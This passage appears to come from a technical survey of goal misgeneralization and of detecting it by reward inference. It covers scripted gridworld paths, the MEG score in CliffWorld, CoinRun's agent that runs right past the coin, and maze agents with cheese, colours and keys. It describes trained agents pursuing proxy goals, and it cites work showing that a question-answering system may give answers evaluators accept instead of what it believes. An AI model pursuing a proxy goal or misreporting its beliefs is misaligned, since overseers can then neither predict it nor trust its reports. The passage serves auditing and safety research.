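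The appendix and the main text are inconsistent about the in-distribution starts, which are random in the appendix but fixed in the main text. With a fixed start, the paths might all approach g from the same side, and cells beyond g could then have the same posterior probability as g. The inconsistency may also explain why the in-distribution and misgeneralizing paths have such different scores, even though both follow the same rule to g in the appendix's script.

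Without the reward that the researchers added by hand, no single candidate would explain the robust case, in which paths end in a different cell every time. An observer who pooled the runs would have to treat most of them as errors, and could mistake a correctly trained policy for a device. An analyst of a trained agent can always add the training reward, because the designers know it, but the proxy is harder to supply. Here the script's proxy was already among the candidates because it was a cell, and every cell was a candidate.

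### From scripted paths to trained agents

This experiment did not use a trained network. The purposeful paths contain no errors, and the policies that generated them pursue exactly the kind of goal that the hypothesis class describes. The results show that the definition works when its assumptions hold, but not how it would perform on a neural network that makes systematic errors or pursues something other than a location.

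With only balloons as candidate goals, the wall-following triangle was classified as a device by more than 25 nats, although Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls. A trained agent with a proxy outside the hypothesis class could likewise be classified as a device, and the analyst would record a capability failure. Some proxies are also simple enough to be devices. Under Orseau and colleagues' formulas, the scores for ten steps straight across an open grid are within a factor of two under both mixtures, because "keep going" is both a short rule and the best route to a cell ahead. This matters for agents such as the one in CoinRun, which runs right instead of seeking the coin.

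Changing goals partway can cause the same mistake. When the triangle switched balloons, a mixture that assumed one constant goal scored 92.1 nats, worse than the device score of 64.5. A mixture that allowed occasional switches scored 30.3, better than the device score. Langosco and colleagues did not allow switches.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes from problems like these that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would have little reason to object, since they call their probability subjective and say that it depends on the observer's background knowledge. In a test of trained agents, a verdict of "device" therefore means little unless the analyst also states the candidate goals.

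Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that analysts will usually struggle to choose a sensible prior over objectives, and that the mixtures soon take too much computation in large, complex environments. The analyst has to work out the best moves for every candidate goal before scoring any path, which is easy for about 400 cells but not for a video game that the agent sees as pixels. Langosco and colleagues also say that the division into agents and devices is restrictive and does not naturally fit systems of several agents.

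Later work has looked for measures that require less computation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) replaces the ε-greedy model with one based on maximum entropy, which may allow neural networks to be used as candidate rewards. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate whether a policy is more likely to have come from optimizing a randomly drawn reward function or from a less goal-directed process, such as drawing the policy itself at random. In one experiment they used 10,000 random environments with ten states each, and they also tried a version on a language model with 7 billion parameters. Evaluating a policy with the trained classifier doesn't require solving for every candidate goal, but the classifier estimates only how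 goal-directed the policy is, not which goal it pursues. It could therefore replace the comparison of agents and devices but not the posterior over goals.

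## CliffWorld: a correctly trained policy with a narrower inferred goal

Reward inference can also return a proxy when a policy is optimal for its training reward. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* reports an example from CliffWorld, a small gridworld. Researchers fitted new reward functions to policies that were optimal for a known reward, and some of these functions predicted the policies far better than the known reward did. The experiments did not involve a trained network, but perfect training would produce an optimal policy.

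### Scoring one reward function at a time

The agent mixture in the previous section averages over many candidate rewards. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) instead measures how much better a single reward function U predicts a policy π than random guessing does. For an agent that chooses among |A| actions at every step, the score is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a|s) − log(1/|A|) ) ], summed over the steps of a run

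Here π_β is the maximum causal entropy policy for U with reliability β, and E_π is the average over runs of the actual policy. Taking the maximum over β means an agent doesn't have to be optimal to get a high score. With natural logarithms, the unit is again the nat.

The paper's example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The mouse moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8, and U is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which gives the mouse a modeled probability of 0.8 of moving toward the cheese. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the score, which is the difference, is 0.19. A mouse that always takes the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69.

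A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The score therefore measures how well the cheese explains the mouse's behavior, and the sign of β shows whether the mouse seeks or avoids it. If the mouse's choices cannot affect U, the score is 0.

Multiplying U by a constant doesn't change the score, because β shrinks by the same factor. Standard maximum causal entropy inference does depend on the reward's scale when an analyst plugs in a known reward directly. For the mouse that always takes the cheese, the average log probability is −0.13 under U and −0.018 under 2U, so the mouse looks more committed to its goal even though only the units have changed.

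To compute the score for a known reward, the algorithm starts with some β and compares how much reward the actual policy and π_β earn. It raises β if the actual policy earns more and lowers β if the actual policy earns less. This procedure finds the best β because the score has only one local maximum. When the reward is unknown, the algorithm represents it as a neural network and adjusts the network's weights along with β, which makes it a form of inverse reinforcement learning. This search can stop at a local maximum below the highest one, so its result is only a lower bound on the best score that any reward in the class could achieve.

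### The CliffWorld experiments

CliffWorld is a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping onto the cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square farther up than its chosen move would. The environment reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 everywhere else. The researchers scored each policy with this reward and with a reward fitted by a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. The network could assign any value to any square.

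The first experiment used ε-greedy policies with ε from 0.1 to 0.9.

| ε | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Fitted reward | 26.1 | 17.4 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall toward 0 as the policy becomes more random, as the researchers expected, but they do not discuss the large gap between the two rows. At ε = 0.1 the agent still makes the best move at least 90% of the time, yet the reward it is pursuing predicts its behavior barely better than chance. This is probably because the score assumes a maximum entropy agent, while an ε-greedy agent's random moves are as likely to take it off a cliff as on a harmless detour. Accounting for those falls requires a β so low that the model predicts many other errors the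 agent never makes. A fitted reward can instead account for them by penalizing the cliff less. An auditor who compared the two scores would reject the training reward, although the agent's only fault is an occasional random move.

The second experiment had no random moves. The researchers enlarged the goal region to two, three and four squares around the top right corner and scored an optimal policy for each version. The last column of the table is the second score minus the first.

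| Goal squares | Environment reward | Fitted reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 | 16.5 |

With one goal square, the environment reward predicts the policy best, and the fitted reward scores lower only because the search is imperfect. With a wider goal region, the fitted reward predicts the policy better than the environment reward does. For four squares the difference is 16.5 nats, so a typical run is about 15 million times as probable under the fitted reward as under the environment reward, even though the policy is optimal for the environment reward.

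The researchers attribute this to the policy having a narrower goal. The policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so it does just as well under a reward given only for reaching those squares. Fewer policies do well under the narrower reward, so success under it is stronger evidence that the policy is deliberately pursuing that goal. Maps of where the agent spends its time support this explanation, since with four goal squares the policy consistently aims for the same part of the region. The researchers do not show the fitted rewards, so the narrower goal is an interpretation of the paths and scores.

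### Why a habit can look like a goal

The narrower reward can gain an advantage only in states where several actions tie for best. For an optimal policy, the best-fitting β is infinite, and the model splits its probability equally among the best actions in each state. If m of the four actions are tied for best, the step adds log(4/m) to the score, which is 1.39 nats when one action is best, 0.69 when two are and 0 when all four are. When only one action is best, the model already predicts it with certainty, so no other reward can score higher there.

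Ties are common in a wide goal region because moving from one goal square to another does not lower the return. If a policy chose at random among tied actions, no reward could predict its actions better than the environment reward, since nothing predicts a random choice better than its true probabilities. The policies in this experiment must therefore have favored some tied actions over others. Training on the environment reward would not discourage this, because every way of breaking a tie earns the same return.

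The agent was trained to reach any of four squares, but an auditor who took the fitted reward literally would report that it had learned to want only some of them. This narrower reward meets the definition of a proxy, since it favors the same behavior from the usual start and could favor different behavior elsewhere. But the agent may just have a habit that doesn't reduce its reward. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes the general problem as one of granularity, with the example of a tennis player who may want to win a match or to win it by a certain margin. In CliffWorld, the inference favors the more specific goal because that goal gives more precise predictions, which happen to be correct.

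### Changing the starting position

The room from the first section can show both the false alarm and a way to detect it. In this version, a second charger replaces the open door on the top left tile, and the training reward is 1 for reaching either charger. The robot starts on the middle tile of the bottom row, three moves from each charger, and always goes up, up, right. An observer considers two rewards, "either charger" and "right charger only", and assumes the robot is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 and divides its deliberate moves equally among the best actions.

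Under the "either charger" reward, left, up and right are equally good for the first two moves, and left and right are equally good for the third. The probability of the run is 0.325 × 0.325 × 0.475, or about 0.050. Under the "right charger only" reward, left is no longer a good move, and the probability is 0.475 × 0.475 × 0.925, or about 0.209. Each run is therefore about 4.2 times as likely under the narrower reward, and ten identical runs are about 1.6 million times as likely. But if the robot breaks ties the same way every time, the ten runs are not independent evidence about its goal.

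Next, the auditor starts the robot on the left tile of the middle row, directly below the left charger. The only best move is up if the goal is "either charger", but to the right if the goal is "right charger only", because reaching the left charger would then end the run without reward. If the robot goes up, the ratio is 0.925 to 0.025, or 37 to 1 in favor of "either charger". Four such runs outweigh the previous ten. If the robot goes right, it accepts two extra moves of discounting to reach the charger it prefers, which gives the auditor much better evidence of a proxy.

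The same test would work in CliffWorld, provided the agent would lose training reward by going to its usual goal squares from the new start. The start should be outside the goal region and closer to a goal square that the agent normally ignores, with ordinary squares on the way to its usual ones. An agent maximizing the training reward would then go to the closer square, while one maximizing the narrower reward would take a detour to its usual squares. Starting the agent inside the goal region wouldn't be enough, because a correctly trained agent could walk across the region to its usual squares without losing any reward.

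*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* models the dangerous case as a shift between training and deployment levels. In almost all training levels, pursuing the proxy leads to the same behavior as pursuing the training reward, but in most deployment levels it doesn't. An auditor can create that shift before deployment by varying where the agent starts.

### When a means looks like an end

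A reward inference can also mistake a step toward a goal for the goal itself. Suppose the robot's designers reward it for a full battery, and its battery level depends only on the tile where it finishes. An observer could describe the robot as seeking a full battery or as seeking the charger tile. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that the second description always scores at least as well. In general, let D be the agent's decisions, T the final target and S a set of variables between them. If D gives no further information about T once S is known, then

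MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

Each side of the inequality uses the best-scoring reward function on its own variables. The inequality holds because any reward on battery levels can be converted into a reward on tiles by giving each tile the average reward that results from finishing there. Every policy then has the same expected reward under both functions, so the two functions lead to the same maximum entropy policies. An observer can therefore make any prediction from tiles that they could make from battery levels, and may be able to make others. The researchers call an intermediate goal of this kind *pseudo-terminal*.

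The theorem does not cover every means to an end. If an agent wants an intermediate variable to take different values in different circumstances, it may not look directed at that variable. The same question applies to Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which are trained networks that gather keys to open chests.

An auditor could cut the power to one of two chargers and let the robot see which one still works. The battery level would then depend on the power supply as well as the tile, so the theorem would no longer apply. A robot whose goal is a full battery would go to the working charger, but one whose goal is to reach a particular tile may not.

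### Chosen variables and visited states

The researchers warn that the score depends heavily on which variables the analyst includes. With a flexible enough class of rewards, every deterministic policy is maximally directed at its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very informative. If the analyst leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score can be misleadingly low. Even recording a variable as yes-or-no instead of on a finer scale can change the score.

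The score also depends on the states the policy visits. Two policies that choose different actions only in the starting state can then visit different parts of the environment and get arbitrarily different scores. The researchers suggest that changing the environment and observing how the behavior changes might separate true goals, which keep predicting behavior, from spurious ones that fit only a single distribution, but they leave this to future work.

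*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how far behavior in one environment determines choices in another. In its example, a medical system chooses between two treatments and knows their effects in its training environment exactly. Patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models of the world can fit everything observed so far and still lead to different treatments for these patients. To rule out a treatment, an observer needs to show that the system expects more from the other one. This advantage could be as low as −0.4 for one treatment and −0.8 for the other, so the observer can't rule out either.

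These figures assume that the observer knows what the system is maximizing. If the system maximizes a proxy that indicates success in at least 90% of the cases where the real measure does, the bounds widen to −0.64 and −0.82. With no assumption about how the proxy relates to the real measure, both bounds are −1, which is uninformative. Data from several environments narrow the bounds, which is a reason to test an agent under different conditions rather than extrapolate from one.

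In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a map from every possible intervention on the environment to a policy, so two agents can behave identically in training and still be different agents. They apply this to question-answering systems, where one system may report what it believes and another may give whatever answer a human evaluator would accept. They prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce the honest system, even if the evaluator never makes a mistake during training.

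Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, told GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance. They did not infer a reward, but one of their tests created a tie like those in CliffWorld, with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A reward fitted to those runs might well give the key some value, even though collecting it took no extra steps. In another maze with a useless key, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs, but 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. The key therefore seems to attract the model slightly, and a fitted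 reward that included it would not be entirely wrong.

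## CoinRun: an agent that runs right instead of seeking the coin

In the gridworld cases, researchers either scripted an agent's paths or calculated its best policy. Langosco and colleagues also trained neural networks to play video games, and one of those agents learned a proxy that nobody had written for it. It played CoinRun, the game that the corridor example's layout comes from, and ran to the right end of the level whether or not the coin was there. Langosco and colleagues ran no reward inference on this agent, but they tested rival explanations of its behavior, and anyone running reward inference would have to choose among the same explanations.

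### The game and the training

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. Software generates the levels so that researchers can test an agent on levels it has never seen, the game's original purpose. In OpenAI's *The generalization challenge*, agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and some of this gap remained even with 16,000. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 levels from a version of the game in Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels. This variety satisfies the first of their two conditions for goal misgeneralization, that training must produce robust skills.

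The agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the right end next to a wall, and collecting it ended the run. Training took 200 million steps, or about 30 hours on a graphics processor.

The training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains two components together. The *actor* is the policy, which chooses moves. The *critic* estimates the agent's future return from the current screen. When a move turns out better than the critic's estimate, PPO makes the actor more likely to repeat it. Both components share an image-processing network, and in this agent they process one frame at a time with no memory of earlier frames. After training, the actor chooses moves without the critic.

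### Randomly placed coins

In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. Langosco and colleagues found the same behavior with ten different random seeds. For comparison, their example of a capability failure in CoinRun is an agent whose view they corrupted by changing the image's contrast.

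They then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in 0 to 20% of the training levels. They counted a run as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of a test level, and as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck in a training level before reaching the coin or the end. With random coins in 2% of training levels, goal misgeneralization fell to roughly a third of its previous rate, and more randomization lowered it further. Capability failures became more common, perhaps because looking for a coin is harder than running right. The two rates come from different sets of levels, so adding them does not give a total failure rate.

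Shah and colleagues replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Across the two experiments, a few distinguishing levels, or a small distance between the coin and the end of the level, was enough to make the proxy of running right earn less training reward than seeking the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if the agent could not see the coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this calculation predicted, so the claim that they ignore the coin may be slightly too strong.

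Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found a similar gap when they trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. Their baseline, a policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down, collected it in 55.50%. With this many levels, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, but the agent could achieve it without seeking the coin, because it avoids monsters and lava and so survives long enough to run into more coins. In one level it kept jumping against the right wall with the coin in plain view behind it. These percentages are not comparable with Langosco and colleagues' rates, because the two groups used different baselines.

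### Right or wall

Langosco and colleagues considered two proxies that could explain why the agent ran past the coin, "move right" and "move to the end wall". They looked for evidence in both the critic and the actor.

For the critic, they used 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The second result is better evidence than the first, which would mean little on its own because the critic predicts future reward, so its estimate should rise toward the end of a training level even if the agent is seeking the coin.

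Langosco and colleagues also mapped which pixels most influenced the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although they caution that the coin might still have some influence. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let their own PPO agents in CoinRun ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making a mistake, and further investigation suggested that this state does not represent the coin at all. If this is also true of Armstrong and colleagues' agent, it collected extra coins because it survived better rather than because it was attracted to the coin.

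To test the actor, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent that seeks the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through every time. If the runs are independent, the true rate of passing through is above 97% with 95% confidence. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, but the actor kept moving right.

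The critic has therefore learned to value the wall, while the actor has learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two have different inductive biases, meaning that they favor different solutions when the training data allow several. This may be partly because their tasks differ. The critic has to predict how close the reward is, and the end wall is a good landmark for that. The actor only has to choose the next move, and in training levels some move to the right is nearly always correct.

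Because of this disagreement, an auditor who read the agent's goal from its value network would conclude that the agent seeks the wall, and would wrongly predict that it stops at a wall it could pass through. Reward inference uses only the agent's actions, so it would estimate the actor's goal.

"Move right" is still an incomplete description of the agent's goal. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a blog post about this experiment, notes that "always travel right" and "reach the end of the level" could lead to different behavior if the agent did not start at the left edge, or if the level did not end at the right edge. One way to distinguish these goals would be to mirror the level, so that it starts on the right and ends on the left. The permeable wall cannot distinguish them, because an agent that wants to reach the far edge of the map would also go through it.

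### What reward inference would return

The results in this table are predictions from the behavior described above, and nobody has measured them. They assume that the observer uses a maximum causal entropy method, that there are plenty of runs, and that the coin is not beside the wall in the permeable-wall levels.

| Candidate rewards | Training levels only | Random-coin levels | Permeable-wall levels |
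|---|---|---|---|
| Coin collected | Training reward | Probably a weaker training reward, with a poor fit | The same |
| Coin, horizontal position, wall contact | A tie among the three | Little or no weight on the coin; position and wall tie | Position, as "move right" |
| Neural network on pixels | Depends on the network's biases | Probably the look of the end wall | Probably the scenery beyond the wall |

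If the only feature is whether the agent collected the coin, the method can only choose a weight for that feature, positive for seeking the coin or negative for avoiding it. The agent reliably reaches the coin in training levels, so the method would return the training reward, and the auditor would see no sign of a problem.

Placing the coin at random would not necessarily correct this. The modeled agent has to collect the coin as often as the real one, about 59% of the time if Armstrong and colleagues' figure applies. An agent that pressed buttons at random would probably die or get stuck before collecting that many coins. The method would therefore give the coin a positive weight, even though running right, which is not in the method's hypothesis class, explains nearly all of the 59%.

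An auditor could still notice that the model fits badly, because the modeled agent would sometimes turn back for a coin it had passed, whereas the real one keeps going. The length of the recording would also affect the result. A run in CoinRun can last 1,000 steps, and an agent that misses the coin may spend most of them jumping against the end wall. If the auditor scores every step, those jumps count heavily against seeking the coin and could push the weight on the coin to zero or below, but they have no effect if the recording stops when the agent reaches the wall.

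A reward class with features for the coin, horizontal position and wall contact contains both of the proxies that Langosco and colleagues tested. If the position feature rewards the agent at each step for being far to the right, the best policy is to stop just short of the coin and stay there, because collecting it ends the run. The trained agent does not do this, so its behavior on the training levels alone would rule out that version. Rewarding each bit of movement to the right avoids the problem.

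In this version, all three goals favor running to the end of a training level, where the coin, the wall and the rightmost position are in practically the same place. The goals would tie, as they did in the corridor.

Placing coins at random would help distinguish the coin from the other two features, but many of the levels would add little evidence. Armstrong and colleagues' baseline collects the coin in more than half of them just by moving right, so in those levels a coin-seeker and a right-mover can take similar routes. The most useful levels have the coin well off the usual route or behind the agent. The method might also give the coin a small positive weight if its modeled right-mover dies more often than the real agent, because that weight would help account for the extra coins the real agent collects.

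Only the permeable wall would distinguish a goal based on position from one based on touching the wall. If a wall-seeking agent made the wrong move 5% of the time, as in the corridor, each step past the wall would favor "move right" by 19 to 1. If a wall-seeking agent were rewarded only for first contact, it would have no reason to stay at the wall afterward, but also no reason to continue right, so 114 crossings out of 114 would still be strong evidence for "move right".

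These comparisons would also take a lot of training time. At 30 hours per agent, training a new agent for each of the three pure goals would take 90 hours. A method that also tries mixtures of these goals would need many more policies, although it could adjust an existing policy instead of training each one from scratch.

A neural network that assigns a reward to each screen based on its pixels can represent goals that nobody thought to list. But in the training levels the coin and the end wall appear on screen together, so the data do not determine which of them should get the reward. The network's inductive biases would determine this, just as the agent's biases determined its goal during training. If the reward network resembles the critic, it may well reward the wall too.

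Research on imitation gives two more reasons to doubt such a reward. According to *BCIRL Learning Generalizable Reward Functions from Demonstrations*, maximum entropy methods learn to assign high reward along the demonstrated paths, which separates expert from non-expert behavior but gives no meaningful reward elsewhere. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) warns that in games with generated levels, the inferred reward overfits to the recorded runs unless there are very many of them. Overfitting is less serious for an auditor than for someone who needs human demonstrations, because a trained agent can play as many levels as the auditor likes. However, more runs of the same kind would not make the reward meaningful away from the demonstrated paths.

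The reward network's input also matters. A network that sees only single frames cannot directly express "move right", because one frame does not show movement. It could instead reward scenery that appears late in a level. In random-coin levels, the agent may spend hundreds of steps at the end wall, and those frames would make up most of the recorded data. The method could then return "reach the wall", which is the critic's proxy, not the actor's. In permeable-wall levels, the reward would have to favor whatever lies beyond the wall. A network that also received the previous frame or the agent's action could express movement to the right, but it would still need levels that distinguish this goal from the alternatives.

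### Related experiments on Procgen and similar games

A non-exhaustive search found no study from 2026 or earlier that ran reward inference on a misgeneralizing agent from CoinRun or another Procgen game. The closest 2026 study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, is about agents in mazes.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes experiments in which agents were trained in gridworlds and scored on both the training reward and a proxy reward chosen in advance, such as 1 for the first time a mouse reaches the corner. The proxy reward played no part in training. The scores suggested that agents that did badly on the training reward could still pursue the proxy, so a lack of skill did not explain the failure. This is a good way to confirm a suspected proxy, but it cannot identify one that the researchers did not think to score.

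Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, learned a reward function from the runs of a Procgen agent. They trained the agent in mazes with cheese in or near the upper right corner, then gave the language model GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and samples of the agent's runs. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's response included the point that the training mazes did not separate the cheese from its location. The researchers recorded 158 more runs in mazes with the cheese anywhere, formed 1,800 pairs, and asked GPT-4 which run in each pair was better. They fitted a reward function to its answers and used it to continue the agent's training. The agent's test reward improved for seven of the ten sizes of cheese region they tried.

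The fitted reward describes GPT-4's preferences rather than the agent's goal. When the agent ran to the empty corner, GPT-4 could rate the run poorly, whereas reward inference would have treated it as evidence that the agent's goal was to get there. The earlier step is more relevant to reward inference because, if a language model can identify what the training environment fails to separate, it can suggest candidate proxies for the hypothesis class.

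### The ACE agent's two reward hypotheses

Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that keeps more than one reward hypothesis, using a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). In the usual training levels, the agent collected examples of situations that earned reward and situations that did not. Each example was the last two frames, with a gray bar to encode the action. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and saved the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward information. ACE compared the new images with the old ones to produce two reward hypotheses, one for getting to the right and one for getting the coin.

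One version of the agent, which the researchers call prudent, maximized the average of the two hypotheses and collected the coin in 65.42% of test levels. For the other version, a person could choose the correct hypothesis by comparing two images, each showing a situation that scored highly under one hypothesis. This agent then trained for 100,000 steps in random-coin levels, with the chosen hypothesis as its only reward, and collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels. It also went back for a coin in a level where the standard agent stayed at the wall.

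The experiment shows that a program can find both the training reward and a proxy in the training data, provided it also has images from levels where the two differ. ACE derives its hypotheses from images with known rewards rather than from an agent's behavior, so they describe which goals are consistent with the training data. They would be the same whether the standard agent had learned to seek the coin or to run right.

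An auditor could combine the two approaches by using ACE's hypotheses as the candidates in reward inference and scoring the standard agent's runs under each. Runs that continue past the coin would then favor the hypothesis that rewards getting to the right. The auditor would not have to think of that proxy, but someone would still have to know to vary the coin's position. Two hypotheses may also be too few, because Armstrong and colleagues did not use a permeable wall, and a hypothesis that gives high scores at the right end could be rewarding either the position or the wall.

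## Maze agents: corners, colors, keys and cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes, and three of those experiments each raise a different problem for reward inference. A location can be a proxy for the reward, two visual features can always occur together, or the agent can seem to value a means more than the end it serves. None of the experiments included reward inference. Another group later studied the internals of one of the trained networks, which offers a way to check an inferred reward.

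### Cheese in the top right corner

The agent is a mouse that sees an image of its maze from above and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

In the training mazes, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" explain the agent's behavior equally well, as "coin" and "right end" did in the corridor. Moving the cheese distinguishes the two goals only in some mazes. The mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path connects any two squares, and the paths to the cheese and to the corner are identical until they fork. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, call the fork a *decision square*. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no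 fork, and the run cannot distinguish the two goals.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region at the top right, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in fully randomized mazes, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising because the proxy was imperfect. In a region of 5 by 5 squares, a mouse that ran to the corner square and stopped would usually miss the cheese. A comment on an earlier forum post by Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), makes the similar point that a mouse that has reached the region still has to find the cheese.

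The larger region can make reward inference more misleading. If the only candidates are "cheese" and "corner", the training runs strongly favor "cheese", because the mouse walks to a different square each time. The observer becomes confident that the mouse is pursuing the training reward, although it may still head for the corner when the cheese is far away. Adding the candidate "reach the cheese if it is in the top right region, and otherwise reach the corner" would prevent this overconfidence. This candidate fits the mouse's behavior in every training maze as well as "cheese" does, but few analysts would think to include it.

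### A yellow gem or a red line

To rule out location as a proxy, Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. In the test mazes, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It occasionally got stuck in a corner. Excluding runs in which the only path to the gem went through the line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow objects.

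The hypothesis class therefore has to include both color and shape. The simplest version gives each feature a weight, so that the yellow line is worth w_yellow + w_line. Training runs can reveal only this sum. In the test mazes, the gem is worth w_yellow and the red line is worth w_line, so the choices reveal the difference between the weights. If the two objects are equally far away and the agent makes a single Boltzmann choice between them, then

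β(w_yellow − w_line) = ln(0.89/0.11) ≈ 2.1

With 102 choices, the 95% confidence interval for this number is about 1.5 to 2.7. In real mazes, the observer must also account for route length, since the agent may have chosen the red line in some runs because it was much closer.

The agent may not have learned to seek yellow either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this environment and tested them in over 10 million runs. They concluded that the agents learn to detect the goal through one color channel of the image, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that relies on the green channel could prefer the yellow gem to the red line without having learned anything about yellow. Offering the agent a green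 object and a yellow one would help distinguish a preference for yellow from reliance on the green channel.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that retraining with a different random seed can change the preference, even when the rest of the procedure stays the same. An inferred reward therefore describes one trained network, so an auditor would have to repeat the inference after retraining. The agents trained on colored shapes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* allow a more detailed comparison of such preferences.

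### Keys as a means or an end

In Keys and Chests, an agent walks through a maze, picking up keys and opening chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless and collecting them lowered its discounted return. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioral objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this proxy partly because keys are a less sparse target than opened chests.

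Training runs give little evidence of whether an agent values keys for their own sake. When keys are scarce, an agent that wants only to open chests picks up every key it can, as does one that also values keys. The theorem about pseudo-terminal goals does not strictly apply here, because the agent must still decide to go to a chest after it gets a key, but someone inferring the agent's goals can still mistake the means for the end.

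Suppose each chest is worth 1, and let the potential of a state be the number of keys the agent holds. With γ close to 1, potential shaping turns the chest reward into a reward of about 1 for picking up a key and about 0 for opening a chest, because the chest's value cancels the drop in potential from using the key. The potential must be 0 when the run ends, so each unused key then brings a penalty of about 1. This shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the chest reward. An analyst who noticed only the reward for picking up keys would report a proxy in an agent that had learned exactly what its designers wanted. The penalty for unused keys distinguishes the shaped reward from a reward for collecting keys, but an agent that uses every key never receives that penalty.

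A detour for a surplus key is better evidence, but its strength depends on the behavior model. Langosco and colleagues trained with γ = 0.999, so a 20-step detour lowers the value of a chest only from 1 to 0.98. A Boltzmann agent with β = 5 would choose the detour almost half the time. But an agent with such a low β could hardly walk straight down a corridor, because stepping away from a nearby chest lowers the chest's value by only about 0.002. To step toward the chest 95% of the time, the agent would need a β of about 1,500, and it would then favor the direct route by more than a trillion to one. The observer should therefore estimate β from parts of the maze where both goals require the same moves.

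Several kinds of test level would help separate the goals:

- The agent already has enough keys for the remaining chests, and another key lies at the end of a side passage. A chest-seeker walks past the passage, while a key-collector enters it.
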